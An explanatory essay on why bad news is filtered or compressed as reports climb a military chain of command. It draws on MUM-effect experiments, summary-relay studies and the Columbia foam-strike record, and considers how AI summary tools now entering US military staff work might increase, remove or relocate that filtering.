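# How bad news is softened on its way up a military chain of command, and what AI summaries change

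## How a report climbs from unit to commander, and where AI summaries now enter

A chain of command is the series of headquarters through which an army sends orders down and reports up. Each level is called an echelon. In the US Army, a company usually has somewhat more than a hundred soldiers and belongs to a battalion. Several battalions make up a brigade, several brigades make up a division, and a corps commands two or more divisions. A handoff occurs when a report passes from one level, person or computer system to the next. A corps commander is four handoffs away from a company in combat. Nobody at corps could read everything that every company writes, so each headquarters condenses what it receives before sending it on.

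Reports can become more favorable as they move up the chain of command, even when the battle is not going any better. Filtering is any change at a handoff that gives the receiver a more favorable picture than the sender had, whatever the motive. It can take the form of softening, where a fact is passed on in milder words or with a better rating, or omission, where the fact is left out. People pass on bad news less readily than good news, a tendency psychologists call the MUM effect. But content that disappears only because a shorter report holds less is compression loss.

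Armed forces have begun to use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, in staff work. A model that condenses or rewrites reports before they reach their readers forms an AI summary layer. Very little research tests what that layer does to bad news in a real military chain of command. Most public information about it comes from officials' remarks, trade reporting and training exercises.

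### One report, five headquarters

In an invented case, Company B has been defending a ridge since dawn. By 7 a.m. it has lost the northern half, its machine guns have a fifth of their ammunition left, and its commander doubts it can hold past noon.

One of the two reports that leave the company is the spot report, which Anderson (2021), in a video for the Army's training command, described as the first means of reporting troops in contact with the enemy. It covers events that could have an immediate and significant effect on operations. New recruits learn to send one, and a companion video by Anderson (2026) follows the task in the Soldier's Manual of Common Tasks.

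The other is the logistics status report, or LOGSTAT, which counts ammunition, fuel, food and other supplies. *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025) follows it from company to division. The company commander is responsible for its accuracy, though the executive officer or first sergeant may gather the figures. In the field it should be a few lines of free text on a vehicle's terminal, or a voice message by radio, because a company in action can hardly fill in a spreadsheet of sixty-odd lines. Even this first report is often wrong for mundane reasons. Barron, who trains units at Fort Irwin, describes platoons that ran out of time to count and sent "No change" instead.

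At battalion, the two reports usually go to different staff sections. The operations section takes the spot report, and the S-4, the logistics officer, takes the supply figures. The S-4 is supposed to compare each company's numbers with a forecast and call the company when they make no sense. The U.S. Army's *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight* describes the same route, in which the battalion S-4 assesses and consolidates the companies' reports and the brigade S-4 validates the result. Barron found that many staffs skip the assessment and just add up the figures they receive and send them higher. The battalion also sends a situation report, a regular summary of how the whole unit stands. A since-replaced U.S. Army (2007) manual of report formats sets out a standard form for both the spot report and the commander's situation report.

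Further up the chain, displays and briefings increasingly replace text. Each staff section keeps a running estimate, its continuous assessment of whether the operation is going to plan. The headquarters combines these estimates with incoming reports into a common operational picture, a shared display of units, threats and supply routes. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) gives a sample daily schedule for a large headquarters. The staff briefs the commander on the situation at 0800, the commander holds a video call with subordinate commanders at 0900, and another update follows at noon. Company B's news reaches the morning briefing only if the headquarters below have finished with it by then. The commander can hear on the video call what a slide left out, but in the sample schedule the call includes only commanders one level down.

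Doctrine also tells staffs to be selective. A commander lists in advance the facts that bear on coming decisions, called the commander's critical information requirements. From the Green Notebook's *Commander’s Focus Areas for Large Scale Combat Operations* (2022) describes a good list as a filter that saves time. A corps commander's list might include the loss of a battalion's position but would not include the loss of half a company's ridge.

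The invented lines below show how the news from the ridge might read at each level. The brigade's slide uses a color scale from green (good) through amber to red (serious trouble).

| Echelon | Who prepares it | Form | What it tells the next reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Commander, with the executive officer or first sergeant | Spot report; free-text LOGSTAT | "In contact since 0540. Lost north half of ridge. Machine-gun ammunition at 20 percent. Doubt we hold past noon." |
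| Battalion | Operations section and S-4 | Situation report; consolidated LOGSTAT | "Company B has lost part of its position and needs ammunition. Battalion continues to defend." |
| Brigade | Operations and logistics staff | Slide with color ratings | "2nd Battalion in contact and holding. One company low on ammunition. Amber." |
| Division | Staff sections under the chief of staff | Commander's situation update | "1st Brigade defending in sector. Ammunition resupply under way." |
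| Corps | Staff sections under the chief of staff | Common operational picture; one line in a briefing | "Division defending in sector." |

Each line may be true when its author writes it. But the doubt about noon is missing by the second row and the lost ground by the third. A reader at corps cannot tell whether the staffs in between cut these details to save space or to spare someone's feelings.

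### What the colors mean

The color is often the first part of a report that a busy commander sees. It is less exact than it seems, because its cut-offs differ between units and regulations. Barron wrote that units have historically gone amber as soon as a supply fell below 90 percent and red at 70. *Black on Ammo Green on Forecasting*, by a logistics officer in the 2nd Infantry Division's artillery, quotes an Army regulation under which green starts at 90 percent, amber covers 70 to 89, red covers 60 to 69, and black means less than 50. (The quoted bands leave 50 to 59 without a color.) In an example from Belzer (2018), in *Assessment-based sustainment reporting*, a private measures fuel by dipping a wooden dowel in the tank, and 10,003 gallons is amber while 9,904 is red because the cut-off is half of capacity.

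Belzer proposed replacing the percentages with the commander's judgment. A supply chain that will not force the fighting units to pause or halt cannot be rated red or black. It is amber if stocks are holding level and green if they are growing. The 593rd Expeditionary Sustainment Command reported this way to its corps in a 2017 exercise. A color chosen by judgment carries context that a percentage lacks, but it also leaves more room for optimism. A commander who wants to look in control can report amber instead of red without misstating any numbers.

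Barron wanted to keep percentages but let stocks run lower before the color changes, to avoid needless emergency convoys. That is sensible logistics, but it also means the same half-empty truck can look better on the slide after the rules change, even though nobody softened the report.

The worked examples use a simpler, illustrative scale that isn't any army's doctrine. A headquarters rates a unit's ability to carry out its task from 0 to 100, with green from 80 up, amber from 60 to 79, and red below 60. Company B is at 45, which is red. If an officer rates it 60 because a resupply has been promised, it becomes amber. If the battalion averages the company's 45 with two neighboring companies at 90, it reports 75, which is also amber.

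### What a language model does when it summarizes

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To get a summary, a user or another program gives it the reports and an instruction, such as a request for five lines for the brigade commander. The model then writes the summary one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the instruction, the reports and what it has already written. Further training on answers that people rated highly has shaped its tone, length and emphasis. This basic procedure has no step that checks whether each fact in the source is in the summary. The commander's doubt about noon appears only if the model's training and the instruction make it likely, and the prose is equally smooth without it. A staff can ask for a source line behind every statement or run a second check against the originals, but someone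 has to set that up and read the result.

Such a model can enter the chain in four ways, with different risks. It can draft the first report, turning the company commander's radio call into a formatted message. It can summarize between levels, condensing a battalion's incoming reports into the brigade's slide. It can answer a commander's questions. For example, the corps commander might ask which companies are short of ammunition and get a reply drawn from the original messages, if the software has access to them and the commander thinks to ask. Or it can stand in for a headquarters, receiving what subordinates send and issuing its own assessments and guidance.

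### What US forces use now

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a Defense Department website launched in December 2025 that gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a higher figure that is hard to reconcile with Harper's. By either count, use has grown sharply from the roughly 80,000 people who, by one official's estimate, were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration.

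These figures count people but don't show what those people do. Harper described the platform's purpose as back-office functions and other tasks, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) covers one such use. Those reports are paperwork, but they also go to an overseer, so the people who write them have reasons to make them sound positive. ChatGPT joined the site on August 31, 2026, and *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) notes that it is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Reports from a unit in combat are usually classified, which puts them outside that clearance. Officials told Harper's conference audience in September that they intend to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks as well, which would remove that obstacle.

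In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, already had a large language model, CENTGPT, on a secret network. AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence* reports a talk about it that October by Sky Moore, the command's chief technology officer. More than 500 people used it to write code, sort documents for disclosure and get the gist of long papers. Moore also described an earlier failure. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, the pace of work jumped, and staff asked for help summarizing meetings and sending the summaries up to the Joint Staff, the National Security Council and others. This proved much harder than Moore's office had expected because each recipient needed a different template, the list of briefers changed at every meeting, and no fixed instruction reliably produced good summaries.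 Models have improved greatly since, so the failure is weak evidence about what they can do now, but the request shows that a senior headquarters wanted AI summaries as soon as a crisis made the reading unmanageable.

The clearest published case of AI processing reports from below comes from the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which trained at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the exercise in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. Over ten days, the intelligence section received more than 25,000 spot reports from drone sensors and other sources, too many for any such section to read carefully, and the brigade processed all of them with AI. But reports that reach an intelligence section mostly concern the enemy, and drone sensors do not soften their reports to protect a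 reputation. The exercise therefore does not show whether the same software would pass on a company's admission that it is losing its ridge. The article also gives no figure for what the processing missed.

The brigade's other uses of AI were for planning, and the resulting documents went down the chain. Three of its staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, described a model that turned a twenty-minute spoken walkthrough of a plan into a draft order half an hour later. In such output they found wrong unit names, inverted phase lines, invented control measures, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes, all in polished prose. The section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the drafts as validated. They also knew the plan, whereas a corps officer reading a summary of a summary about Company B has no such knowledge to check it against.

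In the 2025 school year, the Army's Command and General Staff College used an AI system to play a corps headquarters. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), by the instructor Thad Weist, describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as the staff of a division under that corps. The cell assigned to play the corps consisted of one medical service officer with little experience of targeting. With AI, this officer supplied daily updates on three divisions, damage assessments and new intelligence priorities. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged twenty pages, when in earlier years they had rarely passed three. The system took in reports from below, in the form of the students' briefing slides, but it was used to generate material for the exercise, and nobody measured whether it detected bad news in those slides. From early on, the faculty also fed the system's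 own summaries back into it as reference material. Weist considered this a strength, but he warned that such systems can produce plausible but false damage assessments and that officers short of time may accept them.

Wider use in command posts is still mostly a plan. Heininger (2025) reported in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the Army was working out which AI tools each echelon needs, from corps down to company and below. Nearly a year later, speakers in *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) were still saying that AI might help move intelligence faster up and down the echelons.

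If those plans go ahead, AI summaries could affect the report from the ridge in three ways. They may increase filtering if a model asked for brevity drops the company commander's doubt and a second model at the next headquarters shortens what is left. They may remove filtering, because a model that works from the company's own message can show the corps commander the words "doubt we hold past noon" without passing them through anyone whose career depends on good news. Or they may move filtering to another point in the chain. Someone at division might instruct the model to stress progress. Or the company commander, knowing that corps will now see the first report within minutes, might leave out the doubt, and the corps commander would read an accurate summary of a report that was already too hopeful.

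## Why people hold back or soften bad news

The company commander who leaves out the doubt about noon may be protecting a career. But people also hold back bad news when they have no career at stake, did nothing to cause the news and have never met the person it concerns. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this reluctance in 1970 and called it the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Nearly all the research since then has been done in universities and civilian workplaces, so it is better at explaining why people soften bad news than at showing how often soldiers do it.

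### The message for Glenn Lester

Rosen and Tesser hid the real subject of their experiment by recruiting people to compare deodorants. While each participant worked, someone came in with a message for another participant, Glenn Lester, who had not yet arrived. Some participants heard that Lester should call home immediately because there was very good news for him, and others heard that the news was very bad. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester. Soon an accomplice came in and introduced himself as Lester, and the participant had to decide how much to tell him. According to Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), if the participant mentioned the call but not the kind of news, the accomplice waited about a minute and then said he was anxious about it.

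*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester there was a message. Of those with good news, 82 percent also told him it was good, but only 26 percent of those with bad news told him it was bad, even after he had asked. (Those percentages fit 14 people out of 17 and 5 out of 19.) Nine participants with good news gave Lester the whole message as soon as he walked in, compared with two with bad news, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. On a questionnaire afterwards, both groups felt equally responsible for passing on the message and were confident they had understood it, so mishearing does not explain the gap.

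Almost nobody hid the call itself, but most participants with bad news passed on a true message that left out the unfavorable part, much as the brigade's slide described Company B's battalion as "in contact and holding". The participants had an excuse that an officer lacks, since a stranger could reasonably think Lester's family should break the news.

In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and a colleague tested whether people are reluctant to share bad news with anyone or only with the person it will hurt. Each participant sat in a waiting room with two accomplices, one of whom was expecting news by phone. After both accomplices left, an experimenter gave the participant the message, and then one accomplice returned. When the bystander returned, 85 percent of participants said that the other person's call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the person expecting the news returned, every participant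 passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If headquarters work the same way, staff may discuss a lost ridge before anyone tells the commander.

The effect is moderate. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, put the typical correlation between the kind of news and the messenger's reluctance at .30 to .40, so whether the news is good or bad accounts for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation in how people behave. The rest comes from the person and the situation. Outside the laboratory, staff at an agency for disabled people took longer to communicate refusals of aid than approvals. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

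### Whom the silence protects

Messengers may keep quiet about bad news because they fear being blamed or disliked, because they find it unpleasant to cause distress, or because they want to spare the recipient. The reason matters to a commander who wants honest reports, since a promise not to punish messengers addresses the fear of blame but not the reluctance to upset someone.

In an experiment published in 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether people delay bad news because of private discomfort or because of concern about how they look to others. Participants played test administrators who had to tell a test-taker, who was secretly working with the researchers, that he or she had either excelled at an intelligence test or failed it. Some participants believed that the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror, and others believed they were invisible. Those who had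 to announce a failure while visible took longer than the other three groups, which did not differ from one another. If private discomfort caused the delay, the invisible administrators should have hesitated over failures too. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate to avoid looking callous.

The participants in that study were strangers, who have little reason to care about each other's feelings. Dibble compared strangers with friends, using 330 women in 165 pairs. One woman in each pair took a bogus test of social perception, judging from photographs whether two people were lovers, friends or strangers. The experimenter swapped her answers for a sheet with either 6 or 17 correct out of 20, then gave it to her partner to mark. Dibble measured how long the marker took to say her first word to the test-taker. Markers worried about their own image should have told friends bad news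 sooner than strangers, because a friend's opinion is already settled, while those worried about the other woman's feelings should have waited longer with friends. Markers did delay bad news, but Dibble found no reliable difference between friends and strangers. Closeness may not matter, or the two motives may have cancelled each other out.

In the videotaped conversations, markers questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. They delivered the number but also gave a reason not to take it seriously. A battalion staff can soften bad news in the same way by passing on a company's 20 percent ammunition figure with a remark that the company always counts low.

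Dibble also ran an experiment with 114 participants that added a middling score between the good and bad ones. As the score fell, participants grew steadily more reluctant to share it and delayed longer. So part of the gap between good and bad news comes from people's eagerness to share good news. In a fast-moving battle, favorable reports could arrive first even if nobody suppressed the unfavorable ones.

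A later experiment gave clearer evidence of concern for the recipient. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed the exam score of a close friend who needed 75 percent to graduate on time. The friend then asked them in person, by text or by email whether they knew the result. Among the 309 students who correctly remembered how the friend had made contact, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed, and the channel made no difference.

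The students also rated their own worries. Fear of distressing the friend strongly predicted reluctance, with a standardized coefficient of .79 (a measure of how closely two factors are related when the others are held constant). The coefficient for fear of blame was only .12, and fear of looking bad did not reliably add to reluctance. The difference was smaller when Dibble asked how likely the students were to tell the friend, with coefficients of −.29 for fear of causing distress and −.15 for fear of blame.

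These results do not overturn Bond and Anderson's. The students only imagined the scene and had not caused their friend to fail the exam, so they had little blame to fear. People asked about their motives also tend to give the kinder one, as Bond and Anderson suspected. Bond and Anderson instead measured how people behaved in front of a stranger. A brigade commander is seldom a subordinate's close friend and often writes the subordinate's evaluation, so fear of looking bad probably matters more in an army than in the exam scenario.

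That fear is realistic. In *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu described eleven experiments on how recipients see the bearer of bad news. In one, a messenger only announced the result of a random drawing, yet participants who heard that they had lost liked the messenger less, and they did not react to bystanders in the same way. Recipients disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and their dislike went along with a suspicion that the messenger had meant harm. It weakened when they learned that the messenger wished them well. The first report of a sudden setback, which a commander needs most, is therefore likely to be the most awkward to deliver.

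The evidence is mixed on whether people soften bad news less when they aren't face to face. Lee Sproull and a colleague found in 1999 that messengers who used email gave bad news more completely and with less distortion. Head and colleagues expected people playing managers to use memos and phone calls to avoid passing on a refused budget request in person. Instead, most chose to deliver the news face to face, by two to one when the refusal concerned their subordinates' pay raises. The researchers suggested that in person a manager can explain who is to blame and promise better times ahead. The managers had been told to pass the news on, and apparently all of them did, but most chose the channel that left the most room to soften it.

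### When the recipient is the boss

Glenn Lester had no power over the participants' careers, and they were not to blame for the news from home. But people reporting up a hierarchy often answer to someone who controls their prospects, and the bad news may reflect on their own work.

*Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) reviews two laboratory studies that measured how much information people playing subordinates passed one step upward. Independent judges had marked the important items beforehand. In Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts's 1974 study, participants playing managers in a personnel department passed upward 73 percent of all the information they had and 72 percent of the important items. David Boyles and Harvey Wicker's 1977 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology reported two experiments set in research and development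 projects. Participants passed upward 54 percent of all the information and 63 percent of the important items in one experiment, and 65 percent and 77 percent in the other.

These figures count information of every kind, including detail that subordinates should leave out, so they don't show how much bad news people hide. It is worrying, though, that important items were hardly more likely to be passed up than unimportant ones, and in O'Reilly and Roberts's study no more likely. O'Reilly added in 1978 that even subordinates who trust their superior are biased against sending up important unfavorable information.

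Studies disagree about how much ambition leads people to distort what they report upward. William Read, studying industrial companies in 1962, found that the more subordinates wanted to rise, the less accurate their upward reports were. In 1973 John Athanassiades found more distortion among people with a strong drive to get ahead and among those who felt insecure in their jobs. But O'Reilly found only a weak link with ambition in his 1978 study, and Hugh Burchette and colleagues, who studied four organizations in 1977, concluded that ambition explained little.

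The evidence for a link with trust is stronger. Studies by Read, by O'Reilly and Roberts, by Burchette and colleagues, and by O'Reilly alone found that subordinates who trusted their superior reported more openly and accurately. Barndt called the link strong, but his review gives only its direction, not its size. Open reporting may also build trust, since subordinates who have reported bad news without coming to harm have a reason to trust their superior.

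Subordinates reported more openly to superiors who had influence in the organization, though this mattered much less than trust. That makes sense if influence means the ability to get things fixed. Subordinates have reason to report an ammunition shortage to a battalion commander who can get more from brigade. The findings on ambition and insecurity suggest that power over a subordinate's career has the opposite effect.

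Workplace surveys fit this picture. In 1986, Fulk and Mani questioned more than 300 employees of a public utility, drawn from eight ranks and promised anonymity. According to The Decision Lab, employees admitted to less distortion when they trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor supportive, and to more when they were unsure of their own role. For *Can we talk?* (2021), Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues surveyed the staff of a large healthcare organization over three weeks. They counted employees as silent if they withheld bad news from a supervisor or reported it so vaguely that the damaging details disappeared. Employees who had a good relationship with their supervisor tended to feel more empowered, and those who felt empowered were silent less often. The benefit was larger where people did not treat the bottom line as all that mattered. Both studies rely on people admitting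 to concealment, and neither compares what employees said with what had happened.

People who receive reports may not notice that anything is missing, and a commander who doesn't notice has no reason to look for it. Tourish's *Critical upward feedback in organisations* describes a healthcare organization where researchers surveyed 146 staff, interviewed 15 and ran six focus groups. Staff gave managers little informal feedback, and what they gave was too positive. Senior managers thought they received far more feedback than they did. They were unaware that it was distorted, would not consider that it might be, and discouraged criticism.

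### What pushes soldiers to report

Very little of this evidence comes from uniformed organizations. Athanassiades (1972), in *Communication Distortion*, found that police subordinates distort what they tell their superiors, depending on how secure they feel. Strauss (2011), in *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, studied senior civilian employees of the US Army and found only weak correlations between their willingness to distort bad news and four variables, including the quality of their relationship with the boss. The experiments also cover only a single handoff, so they don't show how much of a message is left after four.

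Rosen and Tesser's participants lacked some of the reasons soldiers have to report bad news. Soldiers have to send spot reports and supply figures as part of their job. Under US military law, a soldier who signs an official statement knowing it is false and intending to deceive can face up to five years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge. The law also punishes dereliction of duty, which can include failing to send a required report. Commanders inspect their units and can count the ammunition themselves. Soldiers can also complain to an inspector general outside their own chain of command, and federal law forbids reprisals against them for doing so.

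The situation can also favor candor. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, whom Barndt cites, argued that subordinates pass information upward when it will not have unpleasant consequences for them, when the superior would find out anyway, or when the superior would be embarrassed in front of a higher boss without it. Combat often meets the second and third conditions. If a company loses a ridge, its battalion commander will soon find out, and one who hears it from brigade will want to know why the company didn't report it. The company also needs help, and it must report an ammunition shortage to be resupplied. Some units may have a reason to exaggerate a shortage.

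People who have a duty to report bad news may do so promptly and still soften it. In a 1979 laboratory experiment on performance feedback, Cynthia Fisher found that people in the superior's role responded faster when a subordinate had done badly, the opposite of what the MUM effect would suggest. But they also made the bad feedback milder.

This suggests that the pressures on Company B's commander differ from one line of the report to the next. Others can check the ammunition count, and reporting it brings resupply. The loss of the northern half of the ridge will come out within hours. The doubt about holding past noon is an opinion, so no inspector can prove that a commander who left it out was lying. Reporting it may also make the commander look weak, and it will have been a false alarm if the company holds. The law on false statements does little to prevent this omission, because the statement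 "continuing to defend" is true.

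## What summarizing loses even when nobody wants to hide anything

The news from Company B's ridge would lose detail on its way up even if every officer wanted the corps commander to know the worst. The company's nineteen words shrink to four at corps. Staffs tend to keep the conclusion and cut the evidence and doubts behind it, because a busy superior wants to know what the evidence means. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) calls this uncertainty absorption: someone close to the facts draws an inference and sends that up instead of the facts. The receiver can seldom check the inference, so whether to accept it depends mostly on trust in the sender.

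Suppose a patrol inspects the only bridge that trucks can use to bring up ammunition. It reports, "Should take trucks. One pier cracked. Too dark to see the far side." A battalion officer shortens this to "Bridge should take trucks, minor damage to one pier," and a brigade officer shortens that to "Bridge open to trucks." The brigade's version leaves out the cracked pier and the fact that the patrol couldn't see the far side, though neither officer lied or had any reason to hide the damage.

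The lost evidence might have meant more to division than to the patrol. Division may know that the river will rise overnight or that the next convoy includes heavier vehicles. An engineer there would worry about a cracked pier but has no reason to worry about a bridge reported as "open to trucks".

Uncertainty absorption can make a situation look worse as well as better. If the patrol had judged the bridge probably unsafe, the same two rewrites could have produced "Bridge closed", and division would have been too pessimistic. The situation looks better when the first conclusion is hopeful and the bad news is in the qualification, as in Company B's report that it is still defending but doubts it can hold past noon.

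### A relay of medical summaries

A message moving up a hierarchy gets shorter and passes through several people. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West separated the effects of shortening and retelling in an experiment with civilians (*Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, 2019). They took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition. An online worker cut an abstract to about 1,000 characters, a second worker cut that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64, less than a line of text. Each abstract went through eight of these chains.

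For comparison, workers also wrote eight summaries at each length directly from each original abstract. These had to be as short as the chained summaries, but only one person came between the source and the reader, so any extra damage in the chains came from the repeated handoffs. All the workers had instructions to convey the most important information, and none had a reason to make a study look better or worse.

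The researchers then listed the main facts in each abstract, covering the participants, the treatment or habit under study, the outcomes and the conclusion. Three people rated each fact as fully captured, partly captured, missing or contradicted in every summary. The researchers reviewed the ratings, paying most attention to the one-third of cases where the raters disagreed.

The chains did worse than the direct summaries, especially on the most important information. At the same length, they represented the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. Minor details, such as how long a study lasted, suffered less from the extra handoffs. Among the facts still fully intact at 64 characters, 29 percent in the chains described the participants and only 4 percent were conclusions, compared with 14 and 13 percent in the direct summaries.

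One chain of summaries began with a study of coffee and mortality. Coffee drinkers at first appeared to have a higher risk of death, but the relationship reversed once the study accounted for smoking and other factors. As the summaries got shorter, this reversal became harder to follow, and the last summary contradicted the study's conclusion. A military assessment can be just as conditional, and it is easy to shorten "We can hold if ammunition arrives by ten" to "We can hold".

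A report's key terms can also survive after its facts are lost. In the chains, the more rounds of summarizing a key term had survived, the more likely it was to survive the next, while facts became less likely to survive with each round. A division officer who searches the summaries for "ammunition" may find the word at every echelon and still not learn that the machine guns are running out of it.

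A knowledgeable officer higher up may not be able to repair the damage. Workers who had scored well on a quiz about the medical topic lost fewer facts than others when they summarized the original abstract, but their knowledge made no significant difference when they summarized someone else's summary. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that the errors were already in the text by then.

When a worker started from the best summary of the previous round, the new summary preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as one written directly from the original. This may be because a clear 500-character text is easier to condense than a jargon-filled abstract. But the new summary was worse at preserving the study's conclusion and main subject. Summaries that kept more of the original terms also lost less in later rounds, which is a reason for staffs to pass on a commander's own words where they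 can.

These workers were strangers to one another and could not phone the previous writer the way a brigade officer can phone a battalion. The texts were medical abstracts, not combat reports, and the experiment did not sort facts into good and bad news. It supports the narrower point that the corps staff would probably keep the doubt about noon more often if they wrote their one line from Company B's message instead of division's summary.

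### The foam strike on Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces e-mails, slides, logs and a meeting transcript from the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, so a reader can follow one warning through several handoffs. NASA is a civilian agency, but its shuttle program also had layers of teams and managers. About 80 seconds after launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1 the shuttle broke up during reentry, killing all seven people on board.

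During the flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage using Crater, a program that predicts how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They did not know exactly where the foam had hit, and they believed it was 640 times larger than the standard piece in the data behind the program, though later analysis put the figure at 400. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, wrote that without better photographs their answers could range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Managers decided against asking the military for photographs. The engineers finished without them and concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

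Their briefing included a slide titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A hurried reader could take this to mean that the tiles had a margin of safety. According to Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information whose analysis the Board printed, "conservatism" referred to the choice of models. In tests, the Crater model had predicted deeper damage than the foam caused, so its errors seemed to be on the safe side.

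That reassurance depended on the foam being similar to the test pieces, and the last two lines of the slide showed that it was not. They put the flight "significantly outside of test database" and gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the test. The slide had only eleven simple sentences, but its title and bullets arranged them in six levels, with this comparison at the bottom. It used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect to damage that could kill the crew. Tufte proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

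The managers in charge of the flight did not see that slide at the meeting where they discussed the damage. They heard a summary of the briefing, which then went through two more written versions.

| January 24, 2003 | Form | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 a.m. | 40-minute briefing with slides, from the engineers to Don McCormack, manager of the Mission Evaluation Room | Five damage scenarios and a sixth unfinished; point of impact uncertain; foam far larger than the test pieces; no danger to the flight found |
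| 8:00 a.m. | Three-minute spoken summary, from McCormack to the Mission Management Team | No burn-through predicted; one case unfinished; "a lot of uncertainty" about the size, place and angle of the impact |
| 8:59 a.m. | Entry in the Mission Evaluation Room's log | Apparently no danger to the flight; tile repairs likely after landing |
| Afterwards | Official minutes of the 8:00 meeting | Nothing about the foam |

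McCormack reported the uncertainty, but he called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and did not mention that they had used it on an object hundreds of times larger than the test pieces. Without that fact, a listener could not judge how much the uncertainty mattered. The log entry omitted the uncertainty. Anyone who relied on the minutes would not have known that the managers had discussed the foam.

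Rocha noticed part of the loss. On January 26 he wrote to McCormack that the management team had probably left thinking all the analysis was finished. By then the engineers had completed the sixth case and again found no danger, and McCormack told the managers so the next day. This corrected the smaller omission, about unfinished work, but still left out the larger question of whether Crater was fit for the job.

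### How much to blame on the slide

The engineers who produced the analysis were not trying to reassure anyone. So many people came to the 7:00 briefing that some stood in the hallway, and requests for photographs had gone up the chain by three separate routes. Tufte noted that the engineers had made the slides in two or three days during a crisis. Haste and habit explain the bad layout better than a wish to hide the danger does.

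Other information was lost during the flight because people stayed silent toward their superiors, not because of summarizing. After managers refused the photographs, the team considered including a slide arguing for them but left it out. Rocha also wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. More space on the slides would not have prevented these omissions.

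Managers were also under pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA headquarters wanted to launch a major part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. If foam was a serious danger, the next shuttle flight would have to wait, and the station might fall behind schedule. At the 8:00 meeting, another manager reported that the crew had heard there were "no concerns" before McCormack had presented the analysis. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, then asked questions that reduced the findings to a repair job after landing.

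One e-mail suggests that a better format would not have been enough. Two days earlier, Ham had asked whether she could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who headed the shuttle's systems integration office, began his reply with "NO". He wrote that it was impossible to rule out "a potential catastrophic event" and listed the parts of the shuttle most at risk. His warning reached Ham, who chaired the group making the decisions, without being condensed into bullets or a three-minute talk, but the managers still did not ask for photographs.

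The engineers' analysis also had a gap that clearer writing could not have filled. Their briefing dealt mainly with the tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. A better slide might have led managers to distrust Crater and look at the wing, but it would not have shown them where the hole was.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It also criticized the agency's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. In Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005), a reader named Will Judge objected that written reports can also bury their conclusions under long introductions and misleading summaries. IEEE's *Engineering by PowerPoint* similarly argues that carefully designed slides can present data clearly.

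That objection is fair, but format still matters. In a page of full sentences, the engineers could have stated first that the model had never been applied to anything near this size. But the managers, who asked for no technical paper or supporting analysis, might not have read it. Pressure can also shape the format. The engineers had already cut their briefing to fit the schedule before it became a three-minute item. An army that replaces its slides with written paragraphs may gain little if commanders still ask only for the bottom line.

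### Nine battalions at 90 and one at 20

Combining ratings into one number can also hide bad news, even when every rating is honest and the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a division has ten battalions, nine rated 90 and one rated 20. The average is (9 × 90 + 20) ÷ 10 = 83, which is green on the illustrative scale. If the division reports its worst battalion's rating instead, the result is 20, which is red.

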